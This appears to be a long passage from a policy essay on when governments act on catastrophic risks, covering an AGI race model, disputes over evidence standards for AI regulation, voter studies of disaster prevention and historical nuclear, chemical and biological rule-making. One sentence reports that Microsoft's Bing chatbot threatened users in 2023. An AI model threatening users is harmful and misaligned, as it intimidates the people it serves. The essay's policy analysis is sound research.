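Rivalry between countries could keep governments from acting even if their voters wanted them to. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, models two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the second state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are

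First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first if the first payoff is larger. The difference between the two payoffs is (1 − 2S)πV − I, because the term for the disaster cancels out. Suppose the prize is 100, the winner takes all of it, the investment is 10, and there is an 80% chance the system is safe. The table shows what happens if a smaller accident (a "warning shot") convinces both states that a disaster would be five times as bad as they had thought.

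| Cost of a disaster to each state | Payoff from going first | Payoff if the rival goes first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

Each state expects to lose in both rows but still prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

A warning shot can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own safety work is better. Suppose a state believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Its advantage from going first then rises from 170 at the lower cost of disaster to 570 at the higher one, because a worse disaster gives it more reason to keep the rival from deploying.

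The main result assumes that at least one state will deploy. If neither did, both would get zero, which is better than any outcome in the table. When the harm from a disaster is set at the lower value, a state would do better to hold back if the chance that its rival would then do the same were above 35%, and at the higher value this threshold falls to 7%. A warning shot could therefore make restraint much easier between states that had any real hope of stopping each other.

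In a 2025 model for the RAND Corporation by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan responds that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The practical disagreement is about whether the United States and China could still stop, which a mathematical model can't settle.

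Tan also assumes that the two states are identical and risk-neutral, and that the loser gets almost nothing. He expects the disaster term to cancel with more than two players as well, but leaves unequal exposure to disaster for later work. If one state expected to suffer more than its rival, the disaster term would differ between them.

He proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could make the first to deploy put up a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Alternatively, a treaty could split the prize. In the example, the runner-up would have to get about 49% of it for the leader to wait as long as is best for both. A warning shot would help if it led to such rules, but the players are sovereign states with no regulator above them. The deposit would be easier to impose on companies within one country.

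Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion without a formal model. He thinks governments can regulate AI use within their borders but will not accept lasting limits on its development, because the military advantages are too large, they can't check whether rivals are complying, and doctors, farmers and software developers would oppose giving up the benefits. He reports that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious version of a June 2026 order on testing AI models because he didn't want to hinder American leadership.

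Koonin may exaggerate how easy it is to hide AI development. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which he says would look from the outside like a weather forecast running on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European compute threshold. A training run many times larger would be harder to hide, though efficient algorithms may eventually make such runs unnecessary.

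### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 the debate over waiting turned to how much evidence governments should have before regulating AI. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted lawmakers to keep existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

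Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If no law requires such documents, some of the evidence legislators are waiting for will not exist.

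They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades.

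The historical comparison with tobacco and climate change is weaker than it looks, because in both cases the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include cases where people asked for more evidence and the alarm proved false. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen researchers had business affiliations that their article did not list. This is a good reason to check the article's claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

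The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, since the rule produces evidence and its worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork. The seventeen researchers asked for high standards of evidence only for highly committal policies, and a reporting rule is not highly committal.

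The researchers also called for a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific capability, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted at the time that this is close to an if-then commitment. The same article noted that nobody should want evidence of an AI catastrophe, because only a catastrophe could provide it.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce more evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one by setting up a government AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world and supports such rules.

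Opponents worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if the reports persuade legislators to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. This reply depends on legislators reading the reports carefully and not letting one alarming incident outweigh a much larger amount of reassuring data.

### Building powers before using them

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They base it on the assumption that AI could transform the economy within ten years, and that a government would need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers.

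Their first priority is information. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They would add audits, whistleblower protections, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new law. They point out that a company could probably have legally released a model to the public without warning, even if it was as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

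The invented example shows why such preparation may be worth paying for. If a warning comes in time 80% of the time, waiting costs 20.8. Suppose a programme costing 1 raises that chance to 95%, by detecting the danger earlier or shortening the response. The total cost, including the programme, falls to 6.95, less than the 10 it would cost to act now. If the programme cost more than about 4, acting now would cost less.

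Preparation is also a form of prevention, however, so it faces some of the same political obstacles. Voters would pay for it now and might never see a benefit. Winter and Bullock consider their plan politically realistic because California and New York have already passed transparency laws. But those laws put most of the work on companies, while the plan calls for a nearly unlimited government budget. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that a given measure was a waste of money, because the stakes are so high. The same reasoning would justify almost any spending against any catastrophe, so it doesn't help a government decide which catastrophes to prepare for.

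An agency that can halt a release may still hesitate to do so because the company is powerful or a foreign rival is close behind. An if-then rule, which Winter and Bullock also support, reduces this problem by fixing the response in advance, but it limits the flexibility they want to preserve.

### Predictions that could be checked

A law that follows a disaster is consistent with nearly all of these theories, so a list of such laws can't show which theory is right. The table gives some predictions that could be used to distinguish between them.

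| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting is sensible | Governments that wait also pay for testing, prepare a response and act quickly on a warning. | They wait without preparing, or ignore clear warnings. |
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A demonstration leads to a law mainly where a proposal and a willing majority already exist. | Laws follow just as often where nobody had a proposal ready. |
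| Near-misses go unnoticed (Leicht) | Near-misses lead to fewer bills than similar incidents that cause harm. | Both lead to bills about equally often. |
| Distrust of prevention (Gailmard and Patty) | Politicians who do more to prevent disasters lose votes. | Voters reward them. |
| Racing (Tan) | Leading countries keep racing after a disaster unless new rules change the payoffs. | They slow down without such rules. |
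| Evidence standards as delay (Casper and colleagues) | Opponents of regulation get the evidence they asked for and then ask for more. | They support rules once the evidence arrives. |

Researchers can test the prediction about voters fairly directly with surveys and election results. Testing Kingdon's theory requires more care, because they would have to record which proposals and majorities existed before each event. The race model is harder to test, since no AI disaster of the necessary size has happened. If the model is right, countries without leading developers would probably regulate sooner, because they have less to lose. The EU's early AI Act fits that prediction, but European legislators could also have acted early because they faced less pressure from AI companies at home.

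The prediction about evidence standards is becoming easier to check. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been only theoretical until the previous year, but that empirical evidence was now appearing. Researchers could compare what sceptics asked for in 2024 with how they respond to that evidence. The comparison would be fairer if people on both sides wrote down now which findings would change their minds.

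Counting attacks can't show whether successful prevention is hiding a danger, because a low count could mean that the safeguards work or that the danger was always small. A better test would be to compare misuse of models that have safeguards with misuse of equally capable models whose weights anyone can download. If criminals did much more harm with the downloadable models, that would be evidence that the safeguards on the others were working.

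## Studies of voters and legislators

In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters punish politicians who spend more on preventing disasters. Political scientists have tested claims like this mainly with floods, storms and epidemics, because governments have spent money on these for decades and voters have had many chances to react. These studies measure whether voters reward prevention, although AI rules differ from flood defences in important ways.

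### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties over the three years before each election. Relief spending mostly went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending paid for measures such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

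Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, and the researchers estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from the same increase in preparedness spending, and estimated its effect at between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 0.1.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%, or $49 million, which is about $7 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. The margin of error on the damage estimate alone gives a range of about $3 to $27, and even $3 would be a good return. The next dollar would probably save less than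 the average one, since governments tend to build the most urgent projects first.

### How far the election results can be trusted

Counties that receive a lot of relief differ from others in many ways, and may be coastal, rural or more conservative. Healy and Malhotra dealt with this by comparing each county with itself at other elections and removing each year's national swing. Their estimate depends on whether counties where relief rose unusually fast also swung unusually far towards the president's party.

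Relief might go to counties that already favour the president's party, rather than win votes for it. A county where the party had done one point better at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, so the researchers controlled for the previous result. The results hardly changed when they also controlled for incomes, total federal spending in the county and disaster spending in neighbouring counties. Because relief wasn't handed out at random, these checks can't completely rule out that a president favoured counties that were already moving towards the party for some other reason.

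Voters may not have known about the preparedness spending, which is a different weakness in that finding. People know when they receive a cheque after a flood, but few hear about a grant for a levee. Suppose a levee wins as much goodwill as a cheque among those who know about it, but only one-twentieth as many people know. The gain from the levee would then be about 0.04 points instead of 0.77, far too small for this study to detect. Voters who value prevention but don't hear about it would therefore produce the same election results as voters who don't care about it.

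Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward spending on preparedness. Voters didn't reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main reason. They didn't respond to larger projects either. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters forget.

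Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that paid them directly. On this evidence, politicians shouldn't expect to win votes with an AI testing institute or a licensing rule, which pay voters nothing directly, or with a collective clean-up after an AI disaster.

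### What people say they want

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median participant gave preparedness $48 million. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. At that ratio, preparedness would have received about $3 million of the $100 million.

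People who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, whether the researchers relied on participants' own accounts or on records of damage and injuries in their counties. This counts against the idea that people must experience a danger before they will pay to prevent it. However, the researchers compared people who were hit with people who weren't, and both groups watch the same news, so the comparison couldn't detect the effect of a disaster that alarmed the whole country equally.

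Information had a modest effect. The researchers told a random third of participants that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness from $44 million to about $49 million. Participants were also not very sensitive to price. When the researchers described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, average support was 63 out of 100 at a cost of $14 million and 68 at a cost of $2 million.

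In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (*Journal of Politics*, April 2026), Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short challenge the view that voters prefer disaster relief to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put spending on prevention first, while 20% chose relief. A majority chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

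People may give the answer that sounds responsible, so the researchers also looked for unprompted support. Before mentioning either prevention or relief, they asked participants what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Later, opposing arguments reduced support for prioritising prevention only slightly more than they reduced support for prioritising relief.

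Participants also rated four imaginary governors seeking re-election, to test whether these preferences would affect votes. One governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, one had refused to do so, and the other two had made the same choices about relief spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

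This is good evidence against the simple claim that voters dislike prevention, but it is a weaker test of Gailmard and Patty's explanation, because the descriptions of the governors gave participants no reason to suspect a hidden motive. Real governors also have opponents who call their projects wasteful. In an interview for Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short said that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan and officials explain why it is needed. An AI law that one party opposed would not meet the condition of bipartisanship.

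Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put only eleven proposals on disaster prevention to a real vote at general elections in the United States. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of legislatures' proposals on all subjects at general elections in a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the prevention figure to 73%. The pandemic may also have raised support in the 2021 survey. By 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the fall for relief, although people still put prevention first.

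### Voters who expect prevention to fail

A study in Malawi helps explain why people might want prevention and still not reward it. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) interviewed 810 people in an area that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament. The descriptions covered separately how much work a candidate had put into a preparedness plan and whether the plan had limited the damage from a flood.

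Candidates gained more support for working on relief than for working on a plan. But a plan that had limited the damage raised their support about as much as donating money to the village. Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention when it works but expect it to fail. People who happened to see more examples of successful plans during the interview also gave candidates more credit for working on one, though this evidence is only suggestive.

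Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained the difference. But the descriptions included the candidates' records on corruption, so participants had less to suspect than real voters do. Malawi's government is also less able to carry out large projects than the US government, so people there have more reason to doubt a politician's plan.

Doubts like these could be a serious obstacle to AI safeguards, because the public doesn't see a company's filters block a request for advice on a weapon, whereas villagers can see that the water stopped short of their houses.

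### What legislators believe about voters

Politicians may act on mistaken ideas of what voters want. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a survey experiment on state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in disaster relief and, like the legislators, was open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

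According to Gilens and colleagues' summary of the study, legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about disaster relief than preparedness. Members of the public who saw their state's disaster spending and past losses thought, on average, that the state should spend about six times as much on both. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on the study, concludes that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by supporting preparedness.

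That advice may be too optimistic, because legislators who misjudge what voters want can still know what wins votes. If Healy and Malhotra's results still hold, a legislator who learned what voters want and moved money from relief to preparedness would probably lose votes, unless voters also heard about the change.

Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can build support for preparedness, so officials don't have to rely on difficult forecasts. This is less helpful for AI, because there is no record of losses from the AI disasters that worry people most, as there is for a state's flood damage over the last twenty years.

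News coverage can change officials' minds. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, who told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had reported on flooding caused by an infrastructure failure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

Disasters can have a similar effect on members of Congress, though they may lose votes for it. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation in the following year. The change lasted, and these members then did worse in elections. Most of them held safe seats, so they could lose some support without being voted out.

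This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that voters punish prevention. However, climate policy is unusually divisive in the United States, and environmental rules impose costs on particular industries. AI rules also impose costs on an industry, so they may resemble climate policy more than flood defences.

### What disasters change in Congress

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland measured how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect the agenda in Washington. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. In his model, the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely it was felt, and how many groups join the debate.

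More attention to disasters doesn't necessarily mean more attention to prevention. Birkland also compared what witnesses talked about at congressional hearings, and the results appear in slides from one of his lectures on MIT OpenCourseWare. At hearings about a specific earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about relief. At other earthquake hearings, they talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress had set up to reduce future damage. At hurricane hearings, they talked mainly about relief whether or not the hearing concerned a specific hurricane.

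Healy and Malhotra's spending figures, which cover twenty years of mostly ordinary disasters, show the same pattern. When disaster damage in a county rose by 1%, federal relief there rose by about 0.07%, but preparedness spending did not change significantly.

Exceptional disasters sometimes led to preventive laws. Birkland credits public anger over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Lawmakers already had proposals before them, so the case fits Kingdon's theory that a crisis produces a law when a proposal is available.

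California's experience shows that a disaster elsewhere can prompt a government to act. In January 2005, experts described the flood risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and supporters cited Katrina in their official argument. The measure won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which stood to gain little directly. Congress also provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control that year.

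This kind of attention fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question allowed only one answer, which explains some of the drop but probably not most of it. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government began an expanded flood protection programme for New Orleans that it expected to finish in 1978. The work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

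### Where the fault seems to lie

Voters' wishes explain little of the American government's neglect of disaster prevention. In surveys, people ask for far more prevention than they get, even when it means higher taxes.

Whether voters can see prevention explains more. People rewarded it when researchers told them that a governor had paid for prevention or that a plan had limited a flood, but voters in Healy and Malhotra's election data, who weren't told, did not. Politicians may be able to earn votes for prevention by making it more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Officials chose the communities,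 so something else about them may explain the result.

Politicians' beliefs about voters probably make the problem worse. An official who expects no reward for prevention has little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it, so the election result seems to confirm what the official expected.

Capability thresholds could help with part of this, because a public test result can show voters and legislators that a model has become dangerous before anyone is hurt. By contrast, people can't see how badly a levee is needed until the water rises. But a test result doesn't show whether a safeguard works, which Hartmann's findings suggest voters also want to know.

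Everyone who took part in the disaster surveys already knew that floods and epidemics happen, whereas many people still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Even someone who strongly favours preventing disasters may see no reason to pay to prevent one that seems imaginary. A demonstration of the danger could therefore matter more for AI than it does for floods.

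## When governments acted on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers

Governments had to decide when to restrict nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals and disease research long before they faced the same decision about AI. Like AI, all three are dual-use, and many of the official documents are now public, so historians can see who knew about a danger and when.

The table gives three dates for each of ten cases: the first serious warning, the demonstration that made the danger plain to governments, and the first rule. In the first six cases, the rule followed a demonstration. In the last four, the rule came before a demonstration or without one ever happening.

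| Case | First serious warning | Demonstration | First rule | Warning to rule | Demonstration to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear test | February 1964: US memo on unguarded plutonium | May 1974: the test | November 1975: export guidelines (voluntary) | 11 years 9 months | 1 year 6 months |
| Iraq's hidden nuclear programme | June 1981: a former inspector's testimony | October 1991: chief inspector describes the programme to the US Senate | May 1997: Model Additional Protocol (binds states that accept it) | 15 years 11 months | 5 years 7 months |
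| Chemical attacks on Iran | November 1980: Iranian broadcasts | 26 March 1984: UN report | 30 March 1984: US export licensing | 3 years 4 months | 4 days |
| Plague bacteria bought by post | October 1985: police link a cult to mass food poisoning | May 1995: the purchase | April 1996: US law on transfers | 10 years 6 months | 11 months |
| Anthrax letters | May 1999: congressional hearing on gaps in the law | October 2001: first death | October 2001: US limits on possession | 2 years 5 months | 3 weeks |
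| Altered H5N1 bird flu | October 2003: National Research Council report | September 2011: results announced | March 2012: US review policy | 8 years 5 months | 6 months |
| Recombinant DNA | September 1973: scientists' letter | None | June 1976: US research guidelines | 2 years 9 months | – |
| Embryo research | July 1978: first birth after IVF | May 2016: embryos kept alive for 13 days | November 1990: British 14-day limit | 12 years 4 months | Rule came 25 years earlier |
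| Nuclear weapons in orbit | September 1960: US proposal at the UN | None | January 1967: Outer Space Treaty signed | 6 years 4 months | – |
| Blinding lasers | October 1986: Red Cross conference | None in battle | October 1995: treaty protocol adopted | 9 years | – |

In the six cases with a demonstration, governments acted a median of about eight and a half months after the demonstration, but nine and a half years after the warning. The four early rules came a median of nearly eight years after the warning, which was only slightly faster. In this small sample, the early rules differed from the others mainly in how long the danger took to arrive. Britain took twelve years to limit embryo research, but still did so 25 years before anyone could come near the limit.

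### India and the nuclear exporters

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. Neither deal included strong safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping used to check whether a country is diverting civilian material to weapons.

In *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Denney told the US secretary of state in February 1964 that India would soon be able to make weapons-grade plutonium free of any safeguards. India's reactor could produce enough for one or two weapons a year. Its operators were changing the fuel about every six months, which is exceptionally often for research but suits weapons production. Denney thought India could build a crude device within one to three years of opening its plutonium plant that May. He considered a test unlikely unless circumstances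 changed, for example if China tested a bomb, which it did that October.

India tested its device on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The test surprised the US government, although it had received many warnings. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, includes a State Department note from January 1972. In it, the department predicted that India could probably hide its preparations, because the United States was making only a modest effort to watch for them. An official review after the test found that there had been "no sense of urgency" and that intelligence reporting on the subject had declined during the previous 20 months.

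This counts against the idea that the US government was sensibly waiting for evidence, since it would then have paid to collect some. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had little interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the warnings were also confusing. Several reports in early 1972 said that a test was imminent, two years before India carried one out. That August, US intelligence put the odds that India had decided to test at roughly even. Five months before the explosion, the US embassy in New Delhi thought a test in the near future was less likely than in previous years.

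The idea of controlling exports predated the test. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that US officials had proposed talks with other suppliers in March 1974, two months before the explosion. The explosion brought the proposal to Kissinger's attention, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on guidelines in late 1975.

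France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and didn't want to look like a member of a cartel. It joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. It also refused to make sales conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, so the guidelines left that condition out. The guidelines remained secret until 1978 and have never had the force of international law.

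The group then stopped meeting for thirteen years. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) attributes this mainly to the dispute with France and to changing American priorities. The guidelines didn't cover dual-use industrial goods, and Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods for its nuclear programme. Without regular meetings, the suppliers took several years to arrange controls on even a few specific items. They adopted a general list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

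### Iraq and the limits of inspection

Iraq had signed the NPT and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 1981, days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a former IAEA inspector named Roger Richter told the US Senate that Iraq could have cheated without getting caught. He said inspectors had the authority to check only the material that Iraq had declared. They gave several weeks' notice, and Iraq could reject inspectors from countries it didn't like. The IAEA's head, Sigvard Eklund, disagreed, saying that inspectors or French technicians would detect secret work "with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated*.

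Richter was right about the gap, but he feared that Iraq would exploit it by secretly making plutonium in the reactor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors instead found undeclared uranium enrichment programmes, which Blix (1991) valued in the billion-dollar range in *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) reports that some of the secret nuclear work had taken place in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting.

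Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, asked for access to suspicious sites, intelligence from member states, and Security Council backing when a country kept inspectors out. He also wanted more money. The agency had 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations, and its budget had not grown in real terms for seven years.

The IAEA quickly made the changes it already had the legal power to make. In 1992, for example, it changed the rules on when countries had to report the designs of new facilities. Wider access for inspectors needed new legal authority, and the IAEA's board didn't approve the Model Additional Protocol, which would provide it, until May 1997. Even then, the protocol applied only to countries that chose to accept it. By March 2023, 141 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page.

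Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, cites this history as an example of the international community waiting for a crisis before acting. He knew the system well from running the IAEA's safeguards department, but he was also arguing for stronger powers. In this case, the crisis only began a long negotiation. If the danger had been growing as fast as AI capabilities are now, the five and a half years between Blix's speech and the protocol would have mattered more than the ten years before the speech.

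### Chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war

Iraq violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925 when it used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s. The protocol, which both countries had joined, banned using chemical weapons in war but not making or owning them, and it had no inspectors.

Iranian radio was reporting Iraqi chemical attacks by November 1980, according to *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War* (1984), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Iran first complained to the United Nations three years later. In February 1984 its foreign minister reported at least 49 attacks and 109 deaths. Other governments showed little interest, though some knew the complaints were true. The National Security Archive reports that US intelligence had confirmed Iraq's "almost daily" use of chemical weapons while the Reagan administration was deciding to support Iraq in the war.

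The UN secretary-general sent four specialists to Iran in March 1984. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes how they took liquid from an unexploded bomb and had laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland test it separately. Both laboratories identified mustard gas. A second sample, which Iranian soldiers said they had collected from another bomb, contained the nerve agent tabun.

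Four days after the report came out, the Security Council condemned the attacks without naming Iraq. The same day, the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to sell certain chemicals to Iran or Iraq. Other governments followed in April, but their lists of controlled chemicals differed and buyers looked for ways around them. Fifteen countries met in June 1985 to coordinate their rules, and became known as the Australia Group.

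The Australia Group's *Background Paper* says that governments acted in April 1984 to meet "the political requirement for a response". The specialists had told the US government little that it didn't know, but they had made the facts public and hard to deny. A demonstration can therefore lead to a rule by putting pressure on governments, even if it tells them nothing new. For AI, a public test result might have more effect than the same result in a confidential briefing.

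The controls made chemical weapons harder and more expensive to acquire, but they didn't stop Iraq. In March 1988 its forces used gas to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. A treaty banning possession of chemical weapons took effect only in April 1997, thirteen years after the UN report.

### American rules on pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a laboratory supply company. The company became suspicious when he called to complain about the delivery. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier.

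An earlier warning came in 1984, when members of a religious cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning by putting salmonella from a commercial supplier on restaurant salad bars. Health officials at first blamed careless food handling, and police found the cult's laboratory only in October 1985. Congress didn't respond by controlling who could buy dangerous microbes.

After the Harris case, Congress passed a law in April 1996 requiring the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. The resulting rules took effect a year later. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received these pathogens, but not if they only kept ones they already had. Witnesses discussed this gap at a congressional hearing in May 1999, but it remained when someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, infecting 22 people and killing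 five. Within three weeks of the first death, the Patriot Act barred several categories of people from having listed pathogens, and a law of June 2002 required laboratories to register the ones they kept.

These laws closed the gap that officials had already identified, but that gap may not have been the one that allowed the attack. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory. Registration wouldn't have kept him from getting anthrax. Ivins died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax used in the attack came from.

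A laboratory demonstration that harmed nobody led to rules on flu research. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had done similar work. In 2003 a National Research Council committee had said that seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible, should be reviewed before they began. The US government set up an advisory board but didn't require such reviews until March 2012, six months after Fouchier's announcement, when it introduced them for federally funded research on 15 pathogens and toxins.

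This is the closest of the ten cases to a capability evaluation, because the danger became visible in a laboratory before any accident or attack. It shows that governments can act on a test result. But the rules have been less stable than those on possessing pathogens. In 2014 the government stopped funding some of these experiments, and in 2017 it allowed them again under a new review process. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. Each of these policies was a condition of federal money or an order from the executive branch, so a new administration could change it without Congress.

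### Rules that came first

Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

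Governments deserve only part of the credit. The guidelines bound only laboratories that received the agency's money, and Congress considered several bills without passing one. The feared accidents never happened, and the agency began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. The guidelines may have been stricter than necessary, but the agency could easily correct that, and Collingridge thought early decisions should be easy to correct.

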